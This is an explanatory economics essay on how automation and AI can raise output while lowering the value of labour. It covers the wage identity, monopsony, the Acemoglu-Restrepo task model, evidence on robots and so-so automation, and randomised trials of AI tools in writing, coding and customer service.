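# How AI can raise output while lowering the value of human labour: displacement, new tasks and the evidence

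## What gives labour its economic value

Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that people performed before. Since the Industrial Revolution it has helped to multiply what a worker can produce in a day, and wages have also risen over the long run. But automation can also raise output per worker while reducing what a firm, or a whole country, gains from adding one more worker. Higher output per worker therefore does not guarantee higher pay, though many people, including economists, have concluded that it must eventually lead to it.

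David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but in 1821 he revised that view in a new chapter of his main book. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, suspect that events in the cotton industry changed his mind. Cotton had become one of Britain's largest industries, yet the real wages of handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820 as power looms spread.

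### Average product and marginal product

Average product is total output divided by the number of workers, which is roughly what news reports mean by "productivity". The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more worker or hour. If ten people in a workshop produce goods worth 100 a day, the average product is 10. An eleventh person would have to share the same machines and floor, so would add less than 10, say 6.

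In a competitive market the wage settles at that 6. If the wage were 5, employers would gain 1 on each extra hire, and their bidding for workers would push the wage up. If it were 7, an employer would lose 1 on the last person hired and would cut staff. Employers therefore hire until the marginal product falls to the wage. All ten people earn 6, provided they are interchangeable, because losing any one of them would reduce the value of output by 6. The marginal products therefore also determine labour demand, meaning how much work employers want to buy at each wage. Employers care about the value of the extra output, so a worker who makes twice as many shirts adds less than before if the price of a shirt has dropped by two thirds.

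### The wage identity

The wage bill is total pay, or wages times employment. The labour share is the part of the value produced that workers receive, so the wage bill also equals output times the labour share. Dividing by the number of workers gives

wage = labour share × output / workers

This is bookkeeping, and it holds whether or not the market is competitive.

In the workshop, output of 100 and a labour share of 60% give a wage bill of 60, or 6 for each of the ten workers. Suppose the owner installs a machine that takes over part of the work. The same ten people now produce 115, and the labour share falls to 50%. The wage bill is then 57.5 and the wage 5.75. Output per worker has risen by 15% and pay has fallen by about 4%, while the owner's income has grown from 40 to 57.5. Output would have had to reach 120 to keep the wage at 6. In general, to keep pay the same, output per worker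 must rise by a factor of the old labour share divided by the new one (here 60/50, a 20% rise).

In a competitive market, the labour share also equals marginal product divided by average product, which is 6/10 (60%) before the machine and 5.75/11.5 (50%) after it. The two products change in proportion only if the labour share stays fixed. It stays fixed in the Cobb-Douglas production function, a common textbook formula, but Acemoglu and Johnson point out that theory does not guarantee this elsewhere. They argue that automation widens the gap between average and marginal product.

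Labour's share of nonfarm business income in the United States fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), and to 52.8% in the next quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Average hourly pay equals labour's share times output per hour, so the fall to 53.7% would have cut pay by 19% if output per hour had not grown. Output per hour had to grow by 23% to offset the fall, and it grew by far more than that over those 65 years, so pay rose. Automation is only one possible cause of the decline, along with globalisation, weaker unions and the rise of dominant firms.

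A falling labour share need not mean falling pay, and Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that it can raise pay. They argue that for each level of capital per worker there is a labour share at which the wage is highest. Automation raises wages in a country above that share, because output grows by more than enough to offset labour's smaller portion. They place the United States and eleven other industrialised countries above it, and attribute about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. The general argument holds, but the estimates are less reliable. The estimated gain depends on the logarithm of capital per hour worked, measured in dollars, so it changes with the unit. Counting capital in thousands of dollars, with the fitted coefficient unchanged, turns the estimated US gain into a loss. Autor and Kausik also assume competition,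 and expect wages to fall when market power lowers the share.

### When employers pay less than the marginal product

Real labour markets are less competitive than the workshop example. Some employers have few rivals nearby, and some have staff who like the location or the hours, or who know little about other openings. These employers can cut pay a little without losing everyone, which economists call monopsony power. They must offer more to attract one more worker, and they usually have to pay existing staff the higher rate too. They therefore stop hiring sooner than competitive employers would, at a wage below the value the last worker adds.

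If a firm loses η% of its staff when it cuts pay by 1%, Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, give its most profitable wage as η/(1+η) times the marginal revenue product, which is the extra revenue from one more worker. Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 4, with a median around 2. At 2, the wage is two thirds of the marginal revenue product, so the workshop would pay 4 instead of 6. Using a different method, *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein, 2022) finds a similar gap in US manufacturing plants, where the average worker earns 65 cents of each extra dollar of revenue they bring in. *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* (Azar and Marinescu, 2024) puts the typical gap lower. It finds across many studies that wages would rise by 15% to 50% if employers lost their power to hold down pay, and an η of 2 implies a rise at the top of that range.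 Caldwell and colleagues warn against converting between estimates of η and estimates of the wage gap, because fairness norms and the need to keep staff motivated also stop firms from cutting pay as far as they could.

Where workers and firms negotiate pay, it also depends on bargaining power, so most of the gains from a new technology may go to the firm if workers are in a weak position. Acemoglu and Johnson stress that British textile workers had neither the vote nor the legal right to bargain collectively. They add that some technologies, such as those that make monitoring easier, shift bargaining power towards employers.

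In a competitive market, nobody will offer a job to someone whose marginal product is below the minimum wage, which is one way surplus labour can arise. Where employers have power over wages, a minimum wage can raise pay towards the marginal revenue product without job losses, and in the least competitive markets it can increase employment.

Azar and Marinescu caution against reading a wage as a direct measure of marginal productivity. This matters for automation because pay can fall when employers gain power over wages, even if the worth of labour has not changed. Yeh and colleagues find that the gap between pay and marginal revenue product in US manufacturing shrank between the late 1970s and the early 2000s and has widened sharply since, so some of the recent weakness in factory pay may not be due to machines. Marginal product still limits pay, because few employers go on paying people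 more than they add. If automation lowers marginal product, unions and wage laws have less room to raise pay.

### From better tools to reassigned tasks

Whether automation can lower the marginal product of labour depends a good deal on how technology is modelled. The older model is Y = F(a·K, b·L), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and technology raises a or b. A higher a makes capital more productive in everything it does, and a higher b does the same for labour.

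Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, work out what this implies for pay. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another when relative prices change. A 1% gain in capital's productivity raises the wage by capital's share of income divided by sigma, in per cent, which is always positive. A 1% gain in labour's productivity changes the wage by one minus that ratio, which is negative only if sigma is smaller than capital's share. Most estimates of sigma are between 0.5 and 1, and capital's share is around 30% to 40%, so on this description a technology that lowers wages would be very unusual. Even at the least favourable end of these ranges, with sigma at 0.5 and a capital share of 40%, a 1% gain in capital's productivity raises the wage by 0.8% and a 1% gain in labour's productivity raises it by 0.2%.

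But a welding robot does not make welders better at everything, and it does not make the factory's other machines better either. It welds. That is the case for taking the task, a unit of work needed for production that a person or a machine can perform, as the thing to study. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use the example of a shirt, which needs design, spinning, weaving and dyeing, and also accounting, transport and sales. A new technology can change how well someone or something performs one of these, or it can change who or what performs it. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, separate four cases:

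| What the technology does | Example | Real wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at a task they keep | A better drill | Small effect; can fall for the workers concerned | Can go either way |
| Makes machines better at a task they already perform | New inventory software in place of old | Rise | Small effect, either way |
| Moves a task from people to machines (automation) | Robots that weld and paint | Can fall for displaced workers | Falls |
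| Creates a new task for people | New programming and customer service functions | Tend to rise | Rises |

Complementary use, a common hope for AI, makes a worker better at a task the worker still performs. It belongs in the top row with the drill, and it does not by itself guarantee higher pay. If customers want hardly any more of the work when it gets cheaper, faster workers will be paid for fewer hours. For this reason, Acemoglu and colleagues object to "augmenting" as a catch-all term for technology that works alongside people.

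In the task view, three effects change the demand for labour. The displacement effect lowers it when machines take over tasks. The productivity effect raises it in the tasks that people still perform, because production becomes cheaper. The reinstatement effect raises it when new tasks appear that people perform better than machines. In the workshop, output grew from 100 to 115 through the productivity effect, and the labour share fell from 60% to 50% through the displacement effect. There was no reinstatement effect because no new tasks appeared, and the wage fell.

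Economists disagree about whether AI will raise or lower wages. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, models the whole economy with AI as a separate kind of capital. In the model, better AI raises output. It also raises wages, unless the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour (how easily one can replace the other) is above a threshold, in which case wages fall. Yango thinks that threshold is well above any plausible value, but the estimates behind that judgement describe past technology, and economists still dispute how easily AI can replace people.

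### Lower pay, fewer hours or fewer jobs

A fall in labour demand can reduce employment instead of wages, so Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) track the wage bill, which reflects both. How a change in the wage bill divides between wages and employment depends on how readily people stop working when pay drops and on how far the market departs from perfect competition.

In the workshop, all ten people could stay on at a wage of 5.75. If a contract or a minimum wage holds pay at 6, the owner reduces labour until the last worker adds 6 to output. With the same machines and a labour share still at 50%, that leaves about 9.2 workers. The owner can cut everyone's week from 40 hours to a little under 37, or let nearly one person in ten go. A 4% fall in the value of labour thus leads to an 8% fall in the amount of work, and the wage bill drops to about 55, compared with 57.5 if pay had fallen instead.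 Steady pay is therefore weak evidence that demand for labour has held steady.

Historically, the fall has come through both wages and hours. Acemoglu and colleagues divided US workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and place of birth, and compared how they fared between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% and its hours of work per person fell by 8.2%, relative to other groups. These comparisons leave out any effect of cheaper production on everyone's pay, so they don't show whether the average worker ended up better or worse off.

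## Displacement: machines take over tasks that people did

### The task model

To explain how losing tasks affects pay, Acemoglu and Restrepo place the tasks needed to make a product on a line from N − 1 to N. The tasks are in order of how well people do them compared with machines, with those that best suit people at the high end. Machines can perform any task up to a cut-off point, I, set by technology, and only people can perform the tasks above it. The line always has length 1, because a new task at the top replaces an old one at the bottom, so N − I is the fraction of tasks that need a person.

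Automation is a rise in the cut-off, I. People could still do the tasks below it, but the model assumes that firms give those tasks to machines because machines do them more cheaply. This assumption matters in practice because a machine that can do a job will not displace the person doing it if the machine costs more.

In the workshop, N is 1, so the tasks run from 0 to 1, and machines do those up to 0.4. Sigma, the model's elasticity of substitution between tasks, is also 1, so each tenth of the tasks accounts for a tenth of the value of output. Output is worth 100, and people earn 60 for the six tenths they perform. A new machine then takes over the next tenth, raising I to 0.5. Output grows to 115 and each tenth now accounts for 11.5, but people perform only five tenths, so their total pay drops to 57.5. This is why the wage fell from 6 to 5.75. All ten people still have work, but they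 are spread over fewer tasks, so each remaining task has 20% more labour and an extra hour adds less than it used to.

### Why labour's share falls whatever sigma is

Sigma need not be 1. Writing Γ (gamma) for labour's task share, Acemoglu and Restrepo derive a formula that covers every value:

labour share = 1 / (1 + c^(1 − σ) × (1 − Γ) / Γ)

Here c is the cost of machine work relative to human work, which equals R/A_K divided by W/A_L. R is the cost of renting a machine, W is the wage, and A_K and A_L measure how productive machines and people are across all their tasks. When sigma is 1, the cost term becomes 1, Γ equals N − I, and the labour share is Γ. For other values of sigma, Γ weights each task by how productive people or machines are in it, and it still equals N − I if productivity does not vary from task to task.

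With productivity constant across tasks and machine work costing half as much as human work (c = 0.5), the workshop's new machine has these effects:

| Sigma | Labour share when I = 0.4 | Labour share when I = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 63% | 53% |
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 43% | 33% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the value 0.8 for US industries. The share falls in every row because I enters the formula only through Γ. A rise in I lowers Γ, which raises (1 − Γ)/Γ and therefore the denominator. Sigma affects how much relative costs matter, but not whether the share falls.

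The table holds wages and machine rents still, and automation will move them. The conclusion survives. In an earlier draft, Acemoglu and Restrepo also express the labour share in terms of the amounts of labour and machinery, L and K, instead of their prices:

labour's income / machines' income = (Γ / (1 − Γ))^(1/σ) × (A_L·L / A_K·K)^((σ − 1)/σ)

If the number of workers and the stock of machines stay the same, only the first term changes, and it falls when Γ falls. The drop is smaller when σ is high, because customers readily buy more of the output of workers crowded into the remaining tasks, so its price falls less. If firms respond to automation by buying more machinery, labour demand can rise, but the labour share still ends up lower.

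These displacement effects apply to the sector that automates. Between about 1850 and 1870, as American farms adopted horse-powered reapers and harvesters, labour's share of agricultural income fell from 33% to 17%. But demand for labour grew in the economy as a whole, partly because activity moved to industry, where workers received a larger share of income.

### What counts as displacement

From a distance, several other changes look like displacement.

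When a machine complements a worker, I is unchanged because the worker keeps the task. Replacing an old machine with a better one also leaves I unchanged, because people had already lost that task. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a deepening of automation. In the formula it lowers c, the relative cost of machine work. If c falls from 0.5 to 0.4 with sigma at 0.8, labour's share in the workshop rises by about one percentage point, whereas the new machine cut it by ten points. But a replacement machine can often do something the old one could not, and that part of the change is displacement.

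Offshoring differs from automation in that people still do the task, but in another country. It may be just as bad for the worker who loses the task, and it may lower the domestic industry's labour share in the same way, so industry statistics alone cannot always separate the two.

Displacement is harder to distinguish from complementary use with AI tools. Suppose a support agent answers a customer's message by working out what the customer wants, drafting a reply, checking it and deciding whether to give a refund. If software now writes the drafts and the agent edits them, the software has displaced the agent from drafting, even though the agent still has a job and may answer far more messages. If answering a message counts as one task, however, the same tool is complementary, so the label depends on how finely the work is divided. How the agent uses the drafts also matters. An agent who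 rewrites most of them is still drafting, and one who approves nearly all of them unread has in effect handed over the checking too.

An AI tool can eliminate the same number of jobs by making workers faster or by taking over some of their tasks, but the two affect the value of labour differently. A team of ten that answers 1,000 messages a day, 100 each, might need only six people after adopting a tool. The tool may have made each person faster, so that six people answer about 167 each. Or it may answer 400 messages itself and leave 600 for people, who still answer 100 each. When the business grows and hires again, the next person adds about 167 answers a day in the first case and 100 in the second. If an answered message is worth as much as before, the first tool has raised the marginal product of labour by two thirds and the second has left it unchanged. Many real tools do some of both.

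The effect on an occupation also depends on how many of its tasks machines take over. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, contrast the automatic telephone exchange, which took over nearly everything that operators did, with software that fills in expense reports for academic economists, who can spend the time they save on research and teaching. Their model therefore includes both the average exposure of an occupation's tasks to new technology and how concentrated that exposure is in a few tasks.

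### Robots in American labour markets

Industrial robots are a good test of displacement because they do little except replace people in particular tasks. The standard definition covers machines that work without an operator and people can reprogram for several manual jobs, such as welding, painting and packing. It excludes looms, cranes and lifts. Between 1993 and 2007 the United States added about one robot for every thousand workers. The car industry had 38% of all robots.

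In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared 722 commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. They had no count of robots in each zone, so they estimated its exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry had adopted nationally. Other factors could distort this comparison. A recession in Detroit, for example, might both cut jobs and change robot purchases, and car makers might buy robots because unions had pushed up wages. To avoid this, they predicted American adoption from adoption in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics.

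One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and hourly wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone that had no exposure. The losses were largest in routine manual work, such as assembly and welding, and larger for men than for women. Among people without a college degree, wages fell at all levels up to the 85th percentile. Highly educated workers did not gain. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the employment loss from the same increase in robots shrank to 0.25 percentage points while the wage loss grew to 1.13%, so more of the adjustment came through pay.

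The method would fail if the industries that adopted robots in Europe were struggling both there and in the United States for some other reason. Several checks suggest they were not. Places that later became exposed to robots had not been doing worse between 1970 and 1990. The results also hold after accounting for offshoring and for imports from China and Mexico, and after excluding Detroit, the most exposed zone. Exposure to other kinds of capital, including computers, was if anything associated with higher employment and wages, which supports the distinction between machines that take over tasks and machinery in general.

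### Why regional and national effects differ

A comparison between regions can show that exposed places did worse than others, but it misses anything that helped or hurt the whole country equally. Robots in Michigan make cars cheaper for buyers in Texas, and the owners who profit from them live in many states. Local estimates leave out these gains but include the damage that job losses do to nearby businesses. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that exposure to robots also reduced employment in construction, shops and personal services, probably because local people had less to spend.

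To estimate national effects, Acemoglu and Restrepo added a model of trade between the zones. In this model, each extra robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and lowers wages by 0.42%. The difference between the local and national wage estimates implies that robots raised wages everywhere by about 0.35% through cheaper goods and shared profits. That gain depends on the model's assumptions about trade, so the national estimates are less secure than the local ones. Migration could bias the comparison between regions the other way, towards understating the harm, because people who lose factory jobs may look for work in unexposed places and so lower pay there too.

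The American stock of robots rose by only about one per thousand workers up to 2007, so the national estimates also roughly describe the total effect over that period. This effect was small for the country as a whole but much larger in a few manufacturing areas.

### Why German workers fared better

Germany adopted many more robots than the United States, adding 4.6 per thousand workers in the average region between 1994 and 2014, yet it shows no net loss of jobs. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied much the same method to 402 German local labour markets. It estimated that each robot displaced about 1.7 manufacturing jobs and that new service jobs, mostly in business services such as IT, cleaning and security, made up for the loss. The margins of error are wide, and under the more cautious of two ways of calculating them, neither the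 factory losses nor the service gains are clearly different from zero.

Dauth and colleagues also used German social security records to follow individuals, which was not possible in the American study. Workers already employed in exposed factories became more likely to stay at the same plant, often in a different role with less routine work. Those who stayed earned more, while those who had to leave their employer lost a good deal of income, so average earnings hardly changed. Young people bore most of the displacement, because factories created fewer openings for them and they started out in services instead. More of them also went to university, so they may not have lost in the long run.

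Dauth and colleagues suggest that dismissal costs encouraged firms to move people to new work. They also found that displacement was concentrated in places with weaker unions. Exports may matter too, since the service jobs appeared mainly where car makers had installed robots, and a large exporter can sell the extra output abroad. The effect on pay is less settled. *German Robots*, an earlier version of the paper, reported that workers had accepted lower wages in exchange for job security, and that robots had raised productivity but not wages.

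The results for jobs are even better in some studies of individual firms. Dauth and colleagues cite one in which Spanish firms added jobs after investing in robots. But a firm that automates early can win customers from rivals that do not, and those rivals then cut staff, so the industry as a whole can lose jobs while the automating firm grows. Dauth and colleagues also cite evidence that older workers are more likely to leave firms that invest in automation, so even a growing firm may displace some of its staff.

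### Who has lost tasks

Robots are one technology in one sector. To measure automation of every kind, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, started from the result that automation lowers an industry's labour share. Their measure, set out in the *Supplement to "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality"* (2022), multiplies three numbers for each group of workers and each industry:

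- the fraction of the group's pay that comes from the industry
- how concentrated the group is in the industry's routine jobs, relative to the average worker there
- the percentage fall in the industry's labour share

A group's task displacement is the sum of its displacement in each industry. If an industry's labour share fell by 20%, a group that earns 30% of its pay there and is 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs as the average has 9% task displacement from that industry (30% × 20% × 1.5). A group that earns 10% of its pay there and has half the average concentration has 1%.

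Acemoglu, quoted in Robohub's *Study automation drives income inequality*, says that differences in task displacement account for 50% to 70% of the change in wage inequality between groups from 1980 to about 2016. These figures describe only the gaps between groups. The measure of displacement relies on falls in labour shares, which can also result from offshoring or growing market power, so Acemoglu and Restrepo also use a version that counts only the part of the fall they can attribute to automation. People who lose their tasks also compete for the tasks of other groups and lower pay there, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call ripple effects.

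Schmidt and colleagues collected American patents from 1836 onwards and had a language model with web search list the tasks of every census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010. The lists closely resemble official job descriptions where those exist. The researchers then measured how closely the text of each patent matched each task. To rule out that inventors were responding to labour market conditions, they also predicted patents in each field from earlier breakthroughs in other fields.

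The matches include well-known cases, such as a cylinder machine for making window glass and the work of glassworks operatives. Drawing on a 1934 study, Schmidt and colleagues note that glass blowers' wages fell by 40% as such machines spread, and that whole skilled trades disappeared.

Across all occupations, employment growth over the next decade was 11 to 13 percentage points lower when average exposure was one standard deviation higher, which is a typical gap between occupations. That is a moderate effect, since growth typically varies by about 75 points between occupations. Growth was 6 to 7 points higher when exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in fewer tasks. This fits the contrast between telephone operators and economists, although this second estimate shrinks and becomes less precise after allowing for how much manual and cognitive work each occupation involves.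 There is no clear relationship from 1880 to 1920, perhaps because the census changed how it classified jobs, or because the machines of that time helped workers more than they replaced them.

The measure does not separate technology that replaces workers from technology that helps them. An accountant's calculating machine counts as exposure just as a telephone exchange does, so the fall in employment shows that replacement was the stronger force on average. New technology for manual tasks reduced employment throughout the period. New technology for cognitive tasks was associated with job growth before the 1960s and with job losses afterwards, as computers and software spread. New technology for tasks that involve dealing with people had no consistent effect.

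Like the regional studies of robots, this study can show which occupations shrank relative to others, but not whether demand for all workers changed. Schmidt and colleagues project that AI will shift relative demand towards jobs with lower pay and less education and jobs that employ more men, which would reverse the pattern of the twentieth century. They assume that AI will mostly take over cognitive tasks that need little experience. If it also takes over tasks that need long experience, the losses would reach further into senior professional work.

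## When productivity gains are too small to make up for displacement

The workshop's machine raised output by 15%, but output had to rise by 20% to keep the wage at 6. The cheaper the machine's work is than the work of the people it replaces, the more output grows. A machine that is only slightly cheaper takes over as many tasks from workers as one that costs almost nothing, but it adds much less to output.

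### The break-even point for wages

Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model gives an exact break-even point if we assume for simplicity that the stock of machines is fixed and sigma is 1. When sigma is 1, every task receives the same share of spending, and the logarithm of output is the average of the logarithms of the task quantities.

Suppose firms move a small fraction of all tasks, x, from people to machines, and machine work costs a fifth as much as human work. The same spending now buys five times as much of those tasks, which raises the logarithm of output by x × ln 5. The other tasks change a little too. Machines now cover more tasks, so each of their old tasks gets slightly less machinery, and people cover fewer, so each of their remaining tasks gets slightly more labour. When sigma is 1 these two changes cancel out, which leaves

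change in log output = x × ln(cost of labour / cost of machine)

Both costs are for the same amount of work, so the ratio is the inverse of c in the labour share formula.

The wage is the labour share times output per worker. When sigma is 1, the labour share equals the fraction of tasks that people perform, so losing x of the tasks lowers its logarithm by x divided by the labour share. Adding the two changes and dividing by x gives

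change in log wage per unit of tasks automated = ln(cost of labour / cost of machine) − 1 / labour share

The first term is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement effect. Wages rise only if the first is larger:

| Labour share | Wages rise only if labour costs more than this many times as much as the machine |
|---|---|
| 70% | 4.2 |
| 60% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 7.4 |
| 30% | 28 |

At the latest American labour share, 52.8%, the threshold is about 6.6. It rises as the labour share falls, because each percentage point of tasks is then a larger part of the work people still do.

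However, a firm gains from automating whenever the ratio is above 1. With a labour share of 60%, automating at any ratio between 1 and 5.3 therefore saves money for the firms that do it but lowers the wage.

In a simple example, workers receive 60 of an economy's output of 100, machine owners receive the other 40, and firms then automate one percentage point of tasks. If labour costs 1.1 times as much as the machines that replace it, output rises by about 0.1%, but total pay falls to about 59.1. Wages therefore fall by about 1.6%, while the owners' income grows by 2.6%. If labour costs ten times as much as the machines, output rises by about 2.3% and total pay rises to about 60.4. Wages then rise by about 0.6% and the owners' income by 4.9%.

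In the second case, wages eventually stop rising, because a fixed stock of machines becomes scarcer as it spreads over more tasks and its cost advantage shrinks. With a starting ratio of ten, this happens after firms have automated about nine percentage points of tasks. If firms can build more machines, wages do better than the formula implies. The formula also treats all workers as one group, so an occupation that loses most of its tasks can be worse off even when the average wage rises.

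### So-so automation

So-so automation replaces workers but lowers costs only slightly. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that, contrary to a common belief, it can threaten wages more than brilliant machines do, because it lacks the large productivity gains that help to offset displacement.

Their example is automated customer service. Companies replaced human representatives with systems that people generally regard as poor, so the gain in productivity was probably small. Part of the companies' saving may not be a productivity gain, because a customer who spends an extra ten minutes working through a phone menu is doing some of the company's work unpaid.

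Whether a machine is so-so also depends on what labour costs. Suppose a machine does a unit of work for 5. If human work costs 50 a unit, the ratio of labour cost to machine cost is 10 and the machine raises wages. If it costs 5.5, the ratio is 1.1 and the same machine lowers them. Cheap and plentiful labour therefore makes automation more likely to reduce labour demand. Falling wages partly limit this effect because they lower the ratio, and firms stop automating when it reaches 1.

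Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this may explain why automation seems to have gone better in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where firms were short of middle-aged production workers, than in the United States. They also link it to the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk's argument that the American economy outgrew the British one in the nineteenth century because its labour was scarcer. These comparisons are only suggestive, because Germany's dismissal rules and car exports may account for part of the difference.

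### Automating the jobs that pay best

Firms also have a reason to automate some jobs when the gain to the economy is small or even negative. Some jobs pay more than the same person could earn elsewhere, perhaps because of a union contract, a licensing rule or an employer who pays extra to keep staff motivated. Economists call the excess a rent. A firm compares the cost of a machine with the whole wage, including the rent. But when the worker stays in the job, the economy gives up only what they would have produced elsewhere, which is worth less than the wage.

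Say a worker earns 27 in a job and could earn 20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for 25. The firm saves 2 by buying the machine, and the worker loses 7. The machine costs the economy 25, but the worker's new job adds only 20, so the economy is worse off by 5.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, estimate how much this mattered in the United States between 1980 and 2016. Jobs lost to automation paid on average about 35% more than the displaced workers' alternatives, the same gap as in the example. Cost savings from automation raised the economy's productivity by 3% over the period, but the loss of well-paid jobs cancelled 60% to 90% of that gain. The loss of this extra pay also explains about a fifth of the fall in relative wages among the groups that automation hit hardest.

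Two kinds of evidence support the claim that firms target well-paid jobs for automation. If they do, pay should fall most for people in the upper part of an exposed group, and the largest losses were in fact between the group's 70th and 95th percentiles. Exposed groups also moved out of jobs that people rarely quit and into jobs that they quit more often, and a low quit rate is one sign that a job pays more than the alternatives.

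The argument depends on the extra pay being a true rent. High pay that makes up for danger or rewards a scarce skill reflects a real cost, so automating such a job is a real saving. Acemoglu and Restrepo exclude such pay from their definition of rents and try to control for it, though it is hard to measure. Their result also requires that rents don't fully adjust. If the worker in the example could agree to stay for 24, the firm would not buy the machine and there would be no waste. Employers with monopsony power have a similar incentive to automate too much, because hiring an extra worker costs them more than that worker's wage.

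### What randomised trials of AI have measured

AI could fall on either side of the break-even point. Software costs little to run once it exists, which suggests a high ratio, but people may have to check its work, and customers may like the results less.

The best evidence on how AI affects particular tasks comes from randomised trials, which give the tool to a random group of workers and compare them with the rest. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed this research and found productivity gains of about 20% to 60% in controlled experiments and 15% to 30% in real workplaces. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) covers many of the same trials, including Noy and Zhang's (2023) trial of writing tasks and Cui and colleagues' (2025) trial of software developers.

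Four newer reports add to these. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, in which AI suggested replies that customer service agents could use, edit or ignore. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial there, in which an AI agent talked to customers itself. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) is about members of the public solving a business problem. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, revisited its own trial with experienced programmers.

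| Trial | Participants | Work | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals | Writing | About 40% less time, about 18% better quality |
| Cui and colleagues | Nearly 5,000 software developers | Software development | 26% more tasks a week |
| *Generative AI in Action* | 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience | Customer chats, with suggested replies | Faster service and better ratings, but no better at solving problems |
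| Wang and colleagues | 647 customer service workers | Customer chats, some handled by an AI agent | Chats open to the AI agent 16.8% shorter, ratings 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale |
| *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* | 1,174 adults | A business problem, in a session of about 20 minutes | Smaller gap between more and less educated people |
| METR | 16 open-source developers | 246 coding tasks in their own projects | 19% more time |

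METR's result comes from the AI tools of early 2025, and the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. METR now thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did then. Its newer data also point to a speed-up but are weak evidence of how large it is. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it could not time tasks reliably when developers ran several AI agents at once.

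The trial by Wang and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of Acemoglu and Restrepo's customer service example. In August 2024 Alibaba gave 302 workers an AI agent that could handle standard enquiries by itself, while a person supervised and could take over. The other 345 workers handled every chat themselves. Only about 6% of the chats were of a kind the agent could attempt.

Without help, the agent finished 35% of the chats it attempted. Those chats were 64.6% shorter than similar ones with a person, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, but they rated the service 0.86 points lower. In 44% of the chats, the enquiry was too hard for the agent and a worker took over. These chats were rated about as highly as those a person handled from the start, but lasted 19% longer. The worst results came when a worker stepped in only after monitoring software had detected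 that the customer was frustrated. These chats lasted 41% longer, ratings fell by 0.93 points, and more customers had to get in touch again.

That looks much like so-so automation, but workers with the agent gave more attention to the chats it could not handle, and customers rated those chats slightly higher. Across all chats, service was 3.2% faster and quality did not clearly change. The technology is also more than two years old, and AI agents have become much more capable since.

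### What the trials cannot show about labour demand

None of these figures is the ratio in the wage formula. Chat length, for example, measures the customer's time in the conversation, and Alibaba's workers typically had about three chats open at once. For enquiries open to the agent, the company paid workers per chat whether the agent or the worker answered, so a shorter chat did not by itself reduce the pay bill. A trial that measures a worker's time still gives an average over the whole job, so a 40% saving could come from displacement with a very high ratio or from complementary use, which the formula does not cover.

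Trials also hold fixed most of what determines labour demand. The experimenter decides who does the work and how much of it there is, so the results don't show whether the employer would go on to serve more customers or employ fewer people. Any effect on market wages would reach workers with and without AI, so comparing the two groups would miss it. The work is also often unrepresentative, as more than 70% of the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. In some of them, the least skilled participants gained most because they handed in the AI's output unchanged, which is closer to automation than to help.

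AI can make beginners much better at a task and also reduce a firm's need for anyone to do it. In trials, beginners tend to gain the most. In a customer support centre that Fruits and Stout describe, AI raised the number of issues that workers resolved per hour by 15% on average and by 36% for the least skilled fifth. But *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which followed whole firms, found that those adopting AI hired fewer early-career workers from outside and shifted towards experienced staff, with no rise in departures.

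### From freelancers to AI subscriptions

Spending records give a more direct view of what firms save. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) compares what thousands of American companies spent from 2021 to 2025 on online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, with what they spent on the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The data come from Ramp, Stevens's employer, which manages other businesses' spending.

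Among firms that were already using the marketplaces in early 2022, freelancers' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms had stopped using the marketplaces by mid-2025.

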